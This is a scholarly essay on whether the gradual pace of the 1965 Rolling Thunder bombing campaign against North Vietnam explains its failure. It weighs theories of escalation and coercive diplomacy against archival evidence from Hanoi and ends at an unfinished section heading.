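In a spiral, each side responds to the other's last step, and both end up worse off than either intended. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the standard account in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Government A feels insecure and builds up its forces. It means no harm and assumes that others can see this. Government B cannot see A's intentions, so it prepares for the worst and builds up its own forces. A sees no reason for B to be alarmed, so it concludes that B must be planning an attack. Each government now has evidence that the other wants a war, although neither does.

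Jervis contrasted this spiral model with what he called the deterrence model, in which one side is an aggressor testing how far it can go, and concessions look like weakness and invite further demands. People who reason this way usually have in mind the 1930s, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler, while people who fear spirals think of the summer of 1914. The two models imply opposite policies, because firmness that stops an aggressor alarms a government that is merely frightened, and concessions that would calm the frightened government encourage an aggressor. Secretary of State Rusk was reasoning from the deterrence model on 17 April 1965, when he refused to suspend the bombing and said that a pause would "only encourage the aggressor".

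So the right policy depends on what the opponent wants, which a government often does not know. Biddle lists some of the questions that Jervis thought policymakers should ask, including whether the two sides value what is at stake equally, find the same threats credible, and care equally about reputation. A government that cannot answer these questions has a good reason to start with a small step. The opponent's response gives it some evidence about which kind of opponent it faces, and if it guessed wrong, it has not yet done much harm.

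Jervis's spiral model is about states, so it can be applied directly to the Vietnam War, but it fits only some conflicts between states. North Vietnam's leaders meant to unite the country under their rule, and the United States meant to prevent it. Both sides understood this well enough, and no reassurance from Washington would have removed the disagreement. The model fits American relations with the Soviet Union and China better. Johnson feared that they would intervene, and neither could be sure how far the Americans meant to go.

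### When answers to answers die out

A simple calculation, which rests on no data, shows how a spiral can start between two governments that both think they are being moderate. Suppose each side answers the other's last step with a fraction *r* of what it perceives, and perceives every step as larger than it was by a factor *e*. Each answer is then *r* × *e* times the size of the step before it. If the first step has size 1, the steps add up to

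1 + *re* + (*re*)² + (*re*)³ + …

When *re* is below 1 this sum approaches 1 / (1 − *re*). When *re* is 1 or more it grows without limit.

| Share of the perceived step that each side returns (*r*) | How much each side inflates the other's steps (*e*) | Each answer relative to the last step (*re*) | Total of all steps, if the first is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.04 | no limit |
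| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.65 | about 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 | no limit |

In the first row both sides see each other's steps accurately and return 80% of what they receive, so the answers shrink and the whole exchange adds up to five times the first step. In the second row both governments still believe they are returning 80%, but they see each step as 30% larger than it is. A step of 1 looks like 1.3, and 80% of 1.3 is 1.04, so every answer is 4% larger than the step that provoked it. After ten answers the total is about 13.5 and still growing, compared with about 4.6 when both see accurately.

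A side that expects such errors can protect itself by responding with less than it perceives. If both sides overestimate each other's actions by 30%, the exchange dies out when each returns less than about 77% of what it perceives. If each returns half, the exchange dies out as long as neither sees the other's actions as twice their real size or more.

This supports graduated responses, but less directly than their defenders sometimes suggest. A smaller first step reduces the total in proportion, but it will still set off an endless exchange if *re* is above 1. Restraint in answering prevents the spiral. Small steps help indirectly, because they leave time to explain what each one means, which lowers *e*. They also help if a third country would join the war at some level of violence, since the exchange may die out before reaching that level.

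A critic can object that *r* need not stay the same. An attack heavy enough to destroy the opponent's means of replying brings *r* close to zero, and the exchange ends after one step. This argument is strong when the opponent is isolated and poorly armed, but much weaker when it has nuclear weapons or powerful allies that can replace what it loses. The Soviet Union and China were already supplying North Vietnam.

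### Osgood's concessions and Ostrom's small fines

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed a way to reverse a spiral. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he advised one side to announce a series of small concessions, carry them out on schedule and invite the other side to reciprocate. Each concession should be easy for the other side to check and too small to endanger the side that makes it. The first side should continue for a while even if it gets nothing in return, because a suspicious opponent will take the first concession for a trick. It should also keep the forces it needs to defend itself, and it should respond firmly but in a limited way to any attempt to exploit its restraint. Osgood called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

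The usual example comes from 1963. On 10 June President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then announced that his country would stop producing strategic bombers. By August the two governments and Britain had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this sequence the Kennedy experiment. It is weak evidence for graduated steps, because the missile crisis of the previous October had given both governments other reasons to want calmer relations.

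Osgood had rival states in mind, so his advice carries over easily in that respect. But he was describing how to reduce tension, which does not by itself show that a coercer should also raise pressure slowly. His conditions do give a standard for judging pauses in a campaign of coercion, and the five-day pause of May 1965 does not meet it. Someone following Osgood would have announced the pause publicly, expected the first rebuff, and continued the pause despite it.

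The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found evidence in a very different setting. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation systems for generations with others that had failed. In the lasting ones, people who broke the rules usually faced what she called graduated sanctions. A farmer who took water out of turn paid a small fine the first time and more if he did it again, and in some places a persistent offender could lose his rights.

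Ostrom thought the small fines worked because a first fine showed the offender that somebody was watching and reassured everyone else that cheats got caught, not because people feared it. Most first offenders were ordinary members who had made a mistake or had a desperate season, and a ruinous penalty would have turned them against the system. But the small fines depended on close monitoring, often by the farmer waiting for the next turn at the water, who had good reason to look.

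Like these farmers, rival states have to police each other without a higher authority, but they differ in most other ways. Ostrom's villagers lived side by side, expected their children to do the same, and had neighbours who could judge disputes. When only two states share an agreement, each judges its own case, and the one that is penalised can retaliate. A farmer who steals water for a night gains little, whereas a state may gain a lasting advantage from breaking a limit. Ostrom's finding therefore applies best to breaches that the other side can detect quickly and that do little permanent harm. Her evidence does not support light penalties for breaches that are hard to detect and impossible to reverse.

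### The cost of false alarms

Another reason to punish first breaches lightly is that a reported breach may not have happened. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that two rivals have agreed to limit some activity and review the evidence once a month. Neither is cheating, but the evidence is ambiguous, and 5% of the reviews wrongly report a breach.

With a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one in a year is about 46% (1 − 0.95^12). If the parties have promised to end the agreement at the first alarm, it will last 20 months on average, and it is more likely than not to be over by the fourteenth month, even if nobody has broken it.

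Under a more patient rule, the first alarm leads only to a demand for an explanation, and the parties end the agreement if the next review also reports a breach. The average wait for two false alarms in a row is 420 months, or 35 years. The response to real cheating is slower, however. If a review catches an actual breach 80% of the time, the strict rule takes about 1.3 months on average to respond and the patient rule about 2.8. The extra month and a half seems worth accepting unless the cheat can do decisive harm in that time.

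The result depends on the errors being independent. If a faulty instrument caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause another the following month, so a repeated alarm proves little and the parties need a different kind of evidence before they act. A cheat who knows the rule can also breach the limit every other month without triggering a response, so the rule needs to count alarms over a longer period.

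### Whether Rolling Thunder tested the idea

Defenders of gradualism argue that the best-known attempt at it failed because Johnson did not follow the method. The officials at Honolulu levelled off the raids about a month after they became regular, in a campaign that lasted more than three years. After that, each month looked much like the last to Hanoi, but the method depends on the target expecting worse.

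The men at Honolulu do not seem to have expected the raids to make Hanoi give way. None of them thought it would come to terms in less than six months, and they believed that what happened in the South would matter at least as much as pain in the North. McCone's record of the next day's White House discussion is in the *Memorandum for the Record*, published by the State Department. McNamara proposed to continue the bombing for six months, a year or more without intensifying it, and he opposed striking power plants, oil or industry. McCone thought this changed the purpose of the raids from making Hanoi seek a settlement to harassing its supply lines. He said Hanoi could absorb such bombing and that it would stiffen North Vietnamese determination.

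Johnson noticed the change as well. According to McGeorge Bundy's notes, he asked whether they were "pulling away from our theory" that bombing would make the North Vietnamese stop. McNamara answered that this had never been the theory. He said they had wanted to raise morale and push Hanoi towards negotiation, and had done so. This was a generous account of seven weeks of bombing, since Hanoi had just rejected the non-aligned governments' appeal for talks. But if the defense secretary could deny that the raids were meant to make Hanoi stop, their failure to stop it is weak evidence against a campaign really designed to do that.

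Several of Schelling's other conditions were also missing. On 1 April, a month after the first raid, Bundy was worried that nobody had worked out what the United States would trade for what. He listed what it could bargain with (the bombing, its troops in the South and economic aid) and the concessions it wanted from Hanoi, such as an end to infiltration, but wrote that they did not need to decide that day how to match them. A week later, at Johns Hopkins University, Johnson offered unconditional discussions and a billion-dollar investment in Southeast Asia's development, in which North Vietnam might eventually share. Hanoi dismissed the money as a carrot to offset the stick. It had little reason to do otherwise, since the Pentagon's historians judged that the actual American terms amounted to a demand for surrender. Huggins, who reviewed the campaign as a test of Schelling's ideas, blamed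 the campaign's failure on American mistakes and the circumstances of the Cold War.

Critics answer that these faults came from the gradual approach itself. The planners of 1964 recommended the slow option because it promised control. A president who can hold at any step, and who faces bad news, nervous allies and a fear of war with China, will sooner or later hold. On this view, gradual campaigns normally level off, so a defender who says the steps should have been steady is recommending something few elected governments could keep up.

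Critics make a similar point about pauses. Nemeth (2009), in *The Use of Pauses in Coercion*, a monograph written at the US Army's staff college, distinguishes pauses that give the target time to reconsider, pauses that reward it and pauses that serve as an ultimatum before heavier force. She argues that all three tend to backfire. Earlier critics had complained that pauses lose time and make the coercer look irresolute, and Nemeth adds that they give the target a chance to put pressure on the coercer in return. She worked from theory and left the case studies to others, so this is a hypothesis. Coercion also seems to need some pauses, because a target has no reason to give way unless doing so brings relief. Her argument is strongest against pauses that the target has done nothing to earn.

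The answer about control is harder to meet. The graduated campaign that the Joint Chiefs would have accepted in 1964, with a decision in advance to see it through, would have met it. That campaign would have been much closer to the action Schelling described, which the side that starts it cannot call back, but Johnson would not commit himself even a few weeks ahead. The defenders are right that Rolling Thunder did not test steady steps, but politicians usually choose gradual pressure to avoid the commitment that steady steps require. The critics' alternative is also untested, because Johnson never tried the 28-day assault that the Air Force wanted.

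Both sides also assume that some amount of threatened pain would have been enough. An article in Military Strategy Magazine objects that Schelling's model leaves out an opponent willing to accept any loss. Schelling later said something similar about the Viet Cong. The Americans had wanted to show that they could bear more pain, he explained, but the Viet Cong "weren't rational". That seems unfair to the Viet Cong. If giving up the war in the South would have cost Hanoi 200 of the invented units above instead of 40, holding out against 100 units of bombing would have been rational, however the Americans had spread them over time.

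## The view that pace was not what decided the outcome

Several scholars doubt that a faster bombing campaign in 1965 would have changed the result. They reason, roughly, that if Hanoi valued victory in the South more than anything American bombers could destroy, the pace of escalation mattered little. They give more weight to how the enemy was fighting, what Washington demanded, or what else the president was trying to protect.

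### Attacking the enemy's strategy

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape analysed more than thirty air campaigns, including those against Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. He sorted coercion from the air into four strategies: punishment, denial, risk and decapitation. Risk means punishing in stages while keeping the worst in reserve, much as Schelling recommended, and decapitation means attacking the enemy's leaders and their means of command. Pape concluded that denial is the key to success, and that it requires more than enthusiasts for air power like to believe.

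For Pape, a slow campaign against North Vietnam's industry and a sudden one differ only in timing, and both rely on inflicting pain. He thought governments fighting over territory will usually endure a great deal of pain, but have little reason to continue once they can no longer get what they are fighting for. He argued, for example, that Japan surrendered in 1945 because the naval blockade and the Soviet attack had ruined its plan for defending the home islands, and that the bombing of its cities mattered much less.

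The last section's invented units can illustrate the difference. Suppose that the South is worth 200 to Hanoi, that unrestricted bombing would do Hanoi 100 units of damage, and that Hanoi puts its chance of eventually winning at 80%. Holding out is then worth 160, which is more than the damage, so Hanoi fights on. If the Americans could cut that chance to 40%, holding out would be worth only 80, and Hanoi should settle, even though the bombing does no more damage than before.

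In Vietnam the Americans could not do this from the air, because the enemy needed so few supplies from outside. The historian Mark Clodfelter gives the figures in *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy* (2015). The communist forces in the South numbered about 300,000 in August 1967, including 250,000 Viet Cong. Between 1965 and 1968 they fought on average one day a month. They needed 34 tons of supplies a day from outside South Vietnam, or about 100 grams per soldier. Even so, mines and booby traps alone killed more than 6,000 Americans in 1967 and 1968.

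Those 34 tons were less than 1% of what North Vietnam imported each day, so its daily imports must have exceeded 3,400 tons. If American aircraft had stopped nine-tenths of them, the rest would still have been ten times what the war in the South required, though the North also had its own people to supply. No bombing schedule, whether the President's or the Joint Chiefs', was likely to cut supplies below what the war needed. The 34 tons were an average, and the Tet Offensive of January 1968, a wave of large attacks across South Vietnam, took far more. But an army that needs little on most days can stockpile for the others, and Clodfelter notes that the bombing did not prevent this.

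The unsigned military-history site Weapons and Warfare quotes Pape as finding "no evidence" that a sharp bombing campaign in 1965 would have worked better than the same campaign in 1967. By 1967 Johnson had let his pilots bomb North Vietnam's power stations, its one steel mill and its only cement factory, and the war went on as before. A critic of gradualism can fairly answer that the North had had two years to prepare, so the 1967 results are an imperfect guide to what the same bombing would have done in 1965. The supply figures are the better argument because they do not depend on that comparison.

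### George's four kinds of pressure

Alexander George, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation and later at Stanford, started his analysis with the bargaining rather than the bombing. *Some Thoughts on Graduated Escalation* (George 1965), which RAND published as an expanded version of a briefing he gave in Washington in November 1965, compares Vietnam with three earlier crises. It describes Vietnam as unusually difficult because the United States was dealing with the Viet Cong, Hanoi, China and the Soviet Union all at once. This complicates the use of bombing to send signals. Leaving Haiphong alone might reassure Moscow, but Hanoi could take it for timidity.

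George developed the idea into a theory with Hall and Simons in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1971), which studied the American handling of Laos in 1961, Cuba in 1962 and Vietnam in early 1965. George used "coercive diplomacy" to mean compellence that a government uses to defend an existing situation, with threats, perhaps a small demonstration of force, and often an inducement. He excluded threats meant to extort something new, which he called blackmail.

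The final version of his scheme has four variants. An ultimatum combines a specific demand, a time limit and a threat that is believable and severe enough to make compliance the better choice. In a tacit ultimatum, the coercer leaves at least one of these unspoken, for instance by massing troops instead of naming a date. In a gradual turning of the screw, the coercer warns at the outset that pressure will rise step by step, then raises it, but sets no deadline. In the try-and-see approach, the coercer makes a demand, takes one step and waits to see how the opponent responds before deciding on another.

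In February 1965 McGeorge Bundy proposed something very close to a "gradual turning of the screw". George and colleagues judged that Johnson in practice did little more than "try and see". William Simons, who wrote their chapter on Vietnam, found that between February and April 1965 Washington never explicitly threatened Hanoi with increasing punishment or indicated when it expected an answer. The administration hinted at heavier raids, but backed away when Hanoi and Moscow called its bluff in mid-April.

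The 1971 book lists eight conditions that favour success. The coercer should be strongly motivated, and more strongly than its opponent. It should have a clear objective, a sense of urgency, enough support at home and usable military options. The opponent should fear an escalation it cannot accept, and the terms of settlement should be precise. George thought three mattered most: the balance of motivation, urgency and the fear of escalation. Success depends on whether the opponent perceives them.

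This theory gives more weight to what the coercer demands than most arguments about pace do. A coercer that asks for little gives its opponent less reason to resist, and its determination is easier to believe if it asks only for what matters greatly to it. George distinguished between demanding that an opponent stop and demanding that it undo what it has done, which is harder to achieve because the opponent must visibly give something up. The enlarged 1994 edition of *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, by George and Simons, added a still harder kind, the demand that an opponent change its own government.

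### Laos, Cuba and Vietnam

| | Laos, 1961 | Cuba, 1962 | Vietnam, early 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American demand | a ceasefire before negotiations | removal of the Soviet missiles | an end to Hanoi's support for the Viet Cong, who were winning |
| Military action | manoeuvres, and about 300 advisers in uniform | a naval blockade | repeated air raids |
| Urgency | an unstated limit on how far the communists could advance | a private ultimatum | no deadline |
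| American offer | a neutral Laos | removal of American missiles from Turkey, promised privately | talks and development aid, on vague terms |
| Result | ceasefire and a conference | the Soviets withdrew the missiles | Hanoi refused |

When President Kennedy took office in January 1961, the Pathet Lao, a communist movement with North Vietnamese and Soviet backing, was defeating the American-backed government of Laos. Eisenhower had wanted to beat the communists there, but Kennedy decided that this was not worth a war and offered to accept a neutral Laos. The communist governments rejected the American-backed proposal, and the Pathet Lao began a new offensive. Kennedy then warned the country on television that the United States might have to act, held military manoeuvres, and ordered about 300 American advisers who had been posing as civilians to put on uniforms and accompany the Laotian army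 to the combat zones. Within days Beijing and Hanoi agreed to negotiate.

In Laos, Kennedy had American military advisers change into uniform, which is about as small a military step as a government can take. Yet George and colleagues called Laos a strong use of coercion and the bombing of North Vietnam a weak one, because they judged strength by what the opponent expected to happen next. Kennedy never said which communist advance would bring in American troops, and David Hall, who wrote the chapter on Laos, could not rule out that Kennedy was partly bluffing.

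North Vietnam was the adversary in both Laos and Vietnam, so the two cases come close to a controlled comparison. Hanoi yielded to a hint of force in 1961 but not to bombing in 1965. George and Simons attribute the difference to what Hanoi had at stake. It could accept a neutral Laos and still hope to win South Vietnam, which mattered far more to it, but in 1965 the Americans were asking it to give up South Vietnam. Allies may also account for some of the difference. Moscow pressed the Laotian and Vietnamese communists to compromise in 1961, while China encouraged Hanoi to resist in 1965.

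The Cuban missile crisis is awkward for both sides of the debate about pace. In October 1962 the Joint Chiefs wanted to open with 500 sorties against missile sites, airfields, ports and guns. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, called an air attack the only effective method. McNamara preferred a blockade because he could increase the pressure later. Kennedy agreed, and deliberately slowed events to give diplomacy time. The blockade stopped further shipments, but the Soviets hurried to finish the missile sites already in Cuba. On 27 October, after Cuba's defenders had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, the president's brother Robert privately gave the Soviet ambassador an ultimatum and told him that the American missiles in Turkey would soon be removed. Khrushchev gave way the next day.

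Kennedy therefore went from a limited step to a deadline within two weeks. Both sides of the debate over graduated steps can cite the crisis, defenders for the blockade and critics for the ultimatum. George would point out that Kennedy wanted only the missiles out. If he had demanded an end to all Soviet influence in Cuba, the Soviets would have had much more reason to resist.

### Ellsberg on why the messages were vague

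Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, took part in both the missile crisis and the Vietnam escalation as a government analyst. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, a draft for a discussion group at the Council on Foreign Relations, Ellsberg (1970) asked why Washington had found it so hard to send North Vietnam a clear message.

He first explained why coercion was easy in Cuba. Americans saw the missiles as a direct threat, and the Soviets had lied about them. Khrushchev controlled the missiles and could remove them without endangering his regime. The Americans believed they could destroy them quickly if he refused. Hardly any of this was true of the insurgency in South Vietnam. American aircraft could punish the North but could not remove the Viet Cong, so Washington was demanding something it could not do itself.

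Ellsberg used two measures of a threat. The first, which he called the critical risk, is the lowest probability of the threat being carried out at which it makes sense for the target to give way. In the earlier example, where Hanoi would lose 100 from unrestricted bombing and 40 from giving up the war, the critical risk is 40%. The second is how likely the target thinks the coercer is to carry out the threat. In Cuba the critical risk was low and the threat was easy to believe, whereas in Vietnam the critical risk was high, the threat was hard to believe, and American officials could do little about either.

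Officials kept their demands vague partly because they disagreed about them. Some did not want to commit the United States to terms that it might later have to compromise. McNaughton called the slow option "progressive squeeze-and-talk", and Ellsberg thought it attracted officials with different aims because nobody had said what the talk would be about or when it would begin. In the 1964 election, Johnson was campaigning against an opponent who favoured bombing, so each public hint of restraint undercut the warnings he had sent to Hanoi. Ellsberg believed that Hanoi's leaders correctly concluded from the campaign that American voters would reward a president for implying that he would stay out of a large war.

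This was an inference about Hanoi by an American who had turned against the war, and it deserves the same caution as McCone's opposing inferences. Ellsberg thought the Joint Chiefs' plan would have done no better. He argued that public doubt, fear of China and Hanoi's determination had made mere threats inadequate, and that they would also have kept the bombing within limits and made heavier bombing inadequate.

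He suspected that the missile crisis had misled people on this point. In 1962 the Chiefs and Acheson had insisted that a blockade could not work, and Acheson still called it a "hundred-to-one shot" after it had succeeded. Officials who remembered that were perhaps too ready to disregard the Chiefs and the intelligence analysts when both doubted in 1964 that limited bombing would work.

The political scientist Wallace Thies argued in *When Governments Collide* (1980) that finely adjusted signals got lost inside both governments. The first weeks of Rolling Thunder fit his argument, since an analyst in Hanoi could hardly have known whether the twelve-day gap after the first raid was deliberate.

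The argument about lost signals weakens the case for gradualism more than the case for its rival. Gradual pressure works only if the target notices and understands small changes, whereas nobody would have missed an assault on 94 targets. But Hanoi or Beijing might have misunderstood such an assault as the beginning of an invasion.

### What else Johnson wanted

Clodfelter divides a government's objectives in a limited war into positive ones, which it can achieve only by using force, and negative ones, which it can achieve only by limiting force. Johnson's positive objective was a stable, non-communist South Vietnam. His negative objectives were to keep China and the Soviet Union from intervening, to protect his Great Society programme against poverty and racial inequality, and to avoid looking like a bully to the rest of the world. He increased the bombing slowly so that he could watch the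 reactions at home and abroad.

McMaster tells a similar story about domestic politics, but presents it as an indictment. Clodfelter's account is harder to use that way, because avoiding a war with China surely mattered more to the United States than an independent South Vietnam. Anyone who says Johnson should have moved faster has to say which of his other objectives he should have risked. When President Nixon bombed the North much more heavily in 1972, he had fewer such worries, and the North Vietnamese had by then switched to a conventional offensive that used a great deal of fuel and ammunition.

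Clodfelter also doubts that the military would have used more freedom well, and some of the campaign's weakness did not come from the White House. In 1966 the Air Force and Navy divided North Vietnam into seven zones, and each had to get the other's permission to attack outside its own zones. They competed to fly more sorties. During a bomb shortage that year, pilots flew with partial loads to keep the sortie count up, and one Navy pilot had orders to attack a major bridge with only cannon fire.

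### Where pace comes back in

George's condition of urgency seems to make pace matter again. A coercer who increases pressure gradually sets no deadline, so by George's own definitions a gradual campaign always lacks one of his three main conditions. George and Simons saw this problem and asked whether only an ultimatum can succeed. The two clear successes among their cases, Laos and Cuba, both involved one, at least tacitly. Two other cases, the Reagan administration's pressure on Libya and on Nicaragua, involved no ultimatum, but their results were too ambiguous to settle the question. George and Simons only expressed doubt that ultimatums are required.

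Urgency can also fail or backfire. In July 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil while demanding that it leave China. Japan's leaders saw their reserves shrinking and decided to go to war while they still could. In 1990 the United Nations gave Iraq until 15 January to leave Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein let the date pass. Urgency is also different from heavy force. Kennedy set his deadline without dropping a bomb, and Johnson could have announced a date for the next small step. McCone and the Joint Chiefs wanted more destruction, while in George's theory the opponent needs a reason to respond soon.

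Those who wanted heavier bombing, whom George called hawks, complained that Johnson should have used a stronger form of coercion. George and colleagues replied that he could not have done so successfully, because six of the eight conditions were missing or weak in Vietnam. A critic can object that several of those conditions depend partly on the coercer, since a president can state a clear objective, set a deadline, spell out terms and frighten the other side. George and Simons accept that a government can help create favourable conditions, but insist that skill cannot make up for their absence.

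The cases cannot settle this, because the conditions occurred together. Laos and Cuba had all eight and Vietnam had two, so these three crises cannot show how much urgency contributed apart from the modest demands. George conceded that his judgements were impressionistic, and he made them knowing how each crisis had ended. Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, adds that George studied only occasions when leaders chose this strategy. Leaders presumably choose it when the circumstances look promising, so studying only those occasions may understate how much the circumstances matter.

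Pape's theory also leaves room for pace, because a denial campaign has to do damage faster than the enemy repairs it. Suppose, for illustration, that an army's supply routes can carry 100 units and that its offensive will fail if they carry fewer than 20. If the attacker destroys 10 units of capacity a week and engineers restore 8, capacity falls to 20 after forty weeks. If the attacker destroys 20 a week, it takes less than seven. If the attacker destroys only 8, capacity never falls. A slow start can therefore make the campaign fail against an army that depends on its supply lines.

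The Viet Cong could have managed on about 1% of what the North imported, so bombing could not have cut off their supplies at any plausible pace. Bombing the fuel stores before the North Vietnamese dispersed them would have done more damage, but the guerrillas hardly needed the fuel. The air defences are a harder case for Pape, whose theory covers the target's prospects but not the coercer's losses. If the Americans had destroyed the first missile sites before crews finished them, the Viet Cong would have gone on fighting, but fewer American pilots might have died while Hanoi waited for Washington to tire.

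## What Hanoi concluded, and whether a heavier attack in 1965 would have worked

Since 1998 the Vietnamese Communist Party has published many of its internal wartime papers, so historians can now check some of the guesses that McCone, Westmoreland and Ellsberg made about what its leaders thought. Critics of gradualism usually claim both that Hanoi saw the slow build-up as a sign of weakness and that it would have yielded to a heavy attack in 1965. Either claim could be true without the other. Hanoi might have thought little of the small raids and endured heavy ones too, or it might have been alarmed by the small raids and yielded to heavier ones.

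### The gamble of December 1963

Hanoi chose a bigger war more than a year before Rolling Thunder. South Vietnamese generals overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem in November 1963. The next month, Le Duan, the first secretary of North Vietnam's ruling party, persuaded its Central Committee to escalate the fighting in the South. According to *The Crisis of 1963 and the Origins of the Vietnam War*, that escalation and the turmoil in Saigon brought the South Vietnamese government to the brink of collapse by late 1964. Nearly 9,000 northern soldiers marched south that year.

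In its resolution, the committee accepted that American troops might come, but thought this unlikely because Washington would fear getting stuck in a long war that left it unable to act elsewhere. The committee expected a wave of attacks in the South to add to that fear, and thought the attacks might defeat the South Vietnamese army before the Americans decided what to do. According to Country Studies' *Escalation of the War*, Hanoi also hoped that Washington would compromise, as it had in Korea and Laos.

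George counts Laos as a success for coercive diplomacy, but North Vietnamese documents suggest that Le Duan may have seen the settlement there as proof that Kennedy wanted to limit American involvement in Indochina. If so, the easy success in 1961 helped persuade him that he could risk a larger war in 1963.

Hanoi therefore doubted American resolve before the first raid of Rolling Thunder, so the small raids could have confirmed that doubt but did not create it. This partly supports the critics' case, because a target that has underestimated its opponent could learn the most from a heavy first attack.

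### What the party expected in the spring of 1965

The historian Pierre Asselin used the party's volume of papers for 1965 to argue, in *Hanoi and Americanization of the War in Vietnam* (2005), that the party's leaders went into a war with the United States reluctantly. On 2 January 1965 the Politburo, the party's inner leadership, was still calling for "big efforts" to prevent a wider war and to reunify the country peacefully. It wanted time to build up the northern economy. It also wanted to rid the party of members whose opinions it considered wrong, which it expected to take most of 1965 and perhaps part of 1966.

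This is hard to reconcile with the soldiers marching south. Asselin wrote that Hanoi tried to rein in the southern guerrillas and failed, but it was also sending them men and weapons. The leaders probably gambled that they could win quickly in the South without a war with the Americans. Historians have since given more weight to Le Duan's role. Lien-Hang Nguyen, in *Hanoi's War* (2012), described how he and his ally Le Duc Tho sidelined colleagues who wanted to put the North's economy first. According to a review published by Vietnam Veterans of America, *Hanoi’s Road to the Vietnam War by Pierre Asselin*, Asselin's later book also describes Le Duan taking real power from Ho Chi Minh.

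The Central Committee held an emergency session from 25 to 27 March, after the first Marines had landed in the South. In its first three weeks, Rolling Thunder had consisted of a few raids on the southern part of North Vietnam. But the committee worried that the Americans might "extend their war of aggression" into the North, which Asselin takes to mean an invasion. He concludes that the leaders expected the Americans to fight savagely and resolutely, and both halves of the country to suffer greatly.

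They acted on this expectation. In April the government extended soldiers' service indefinitely and authorised the recall of discharged men, and by the end of the year it had mobilised about 290,000 more troops. The militia grew from 1.4 million in 1964 to 2 million in mid-1965. Dispersed workshops gradually replaced large factories, and the party told each province to feed and supply itself. Asselin adds that most villagers had to change little, because their villages had traditionally run their own affairs.

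The Australian journalist Wilfred Burchett visited the North in February 1966 and again that spring. In *Vietnam North*, Burchett (1966) reported often hearing the phrase "Prepare for the worst", which had become almost a slogan among the people directing military and economic strategy. He sympathised with Hanoi and saw what his hosts chose to show him, so his book is better evidence of what officials wanted foreigners to hear than of what they believed. But the party had told its own members much the same thing a year earlier.

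Leaders who had concluded that the Americans would never do much more would have had little reason to prepare for an invasion. On this evidence the critics are wrong, at least about the first weeks of the campaign, though governments also prepare for dangers they think unlikely, and warning of a savage enemy is a good way to get more work out of party members. Hanoi may have respected what the United States could do while doubting how long it would go on doing it. The Wilson Quarterly quotes a communist slogan of mid-1965, "The Greater U.S. Intervention, the Greater U.S. Defeat." A leadership that believed this was counting on American impatience, and a heavier opening attack would not obviously have changed its mind.

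Asselin's explanation of why Hanoi refused to negotiate also has little to do with the pace of the bombing. The party's leaders felt cheated by the 1954 Geneva agreement, which was supposed to lead to elections and reunification. Many southern communists suspected the North of putting its own interests first, and talks would have confirmed their suspicion. At its March session, seven weeks before Johnson's pause of 13 May, the party concluded that the Americans would negotiate only to improve their position on the battlefield, to prepare a wider war or to stop the revolution in the South. When Hanoi called the pause a trick, it was repeating what it had already decided about any American offer, so we can learn little from its reply about whether the pause looked weak.

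Asselin acknowledges the limits of his source. One committee chose the documents, a second edited them for content, and a council of thirteen approved the result. The party's archives were still closed to foreigners when he wrote. Editors in Hanoi had an interest in showing that the leadership had foreseen the struggle ahead.

Uncut Politburo minutes from February to June 1965 and Le Duan's full correspondence with his commanders in the South would do much to settle whether Hanoi saw the campaign as a sign of weakness, especially where they forecast what the Americans would do next. If the forecasts became less grim after the raids levelled off in April, or after the pause in May, the critics would be right about how Hanoi read the campaign, though not about its opening. If the forecasts stayed as grim as they were in March, the argument about resolve would lose most of its force, but the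 argument about adaptation would still hold.

### Bui Tin's testimony

The North Vietnamese witness critics cite most is Bui Tin, a former colonel on the army's general staff who accepted South Vietnam's surrender in Saigon in 1975. He grew disillusioned with the communist government and left for Paris in 1990. In August 1995 the Wall Street Journal published extracts from an interview with him by Stephen Young, a Minnesota lawyer and human-rights activist. The next day Dornan, a California congressman, had them printed in the Congressional Record at the end of a speech attacking President Clinton for seeking normal relations with Hanoi (Dornan 1995, *Korean War Memorial*).

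Bui Tin told Young that the bombing "would have hurt our efforts" if the Americans had concentrated it at one time. Because Johnson expanded it in slow stages, he said, it "didn't worry us", and Hanoi had plenty of time to prepare alternative routes and facilities. He added that the government always kept enough rice stored to feed people for months if a harvest failed.

Bui Tin was speaking thirty years after the event, as an exile, to an American who shared his dislike of the government he had left. As a staff officer he had been well placed to know about roads and supplies, but he had not been in the Politburo. His emphasis also seems to have changed with his circumstances. In 1981 he recorded an interview for an American television history of the war, according to Digital Commonwealth's catalogue entry *Interview with Bui Tin* (1981). In the interviews for that series, which the Boston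 broadcaster WGBH has published, he said that the main object of the Tet Offensive was to destroy enemy forces, and that the effect on American politics would follow from this. In 1995 he said that Hanoi had designed Tet to influence American opinion. The two accounts are compatible, but the second was closer to what many American veterans already believed.

His remark about having time to prepare fits the party's papers, which show the dispersal beginning in the spring of 1965, but his remark about not worrying does not. He was describing the whole of Johnson's campaign, so that remark and the papers could both be accurate if the leaders were alarmed in March 1965 and relaxed as similar raids continued month after month. In that case, his account would be evidence against the "plateau" agreed at Honolulu more than against a gradual start.

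He also claimed less than people who quote him tend to suggest. When Young asked how the Americans could have won, he said they should have sent troops into Laos to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the route that carried men and supplies to the South. Asked if there was anything else, he said they should have trained South Vietnam's generals. He discussed the bombing of the North only when Young raised it, and never said that a concentrated attack would have made Hanoi stop.

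### What Americans predicted

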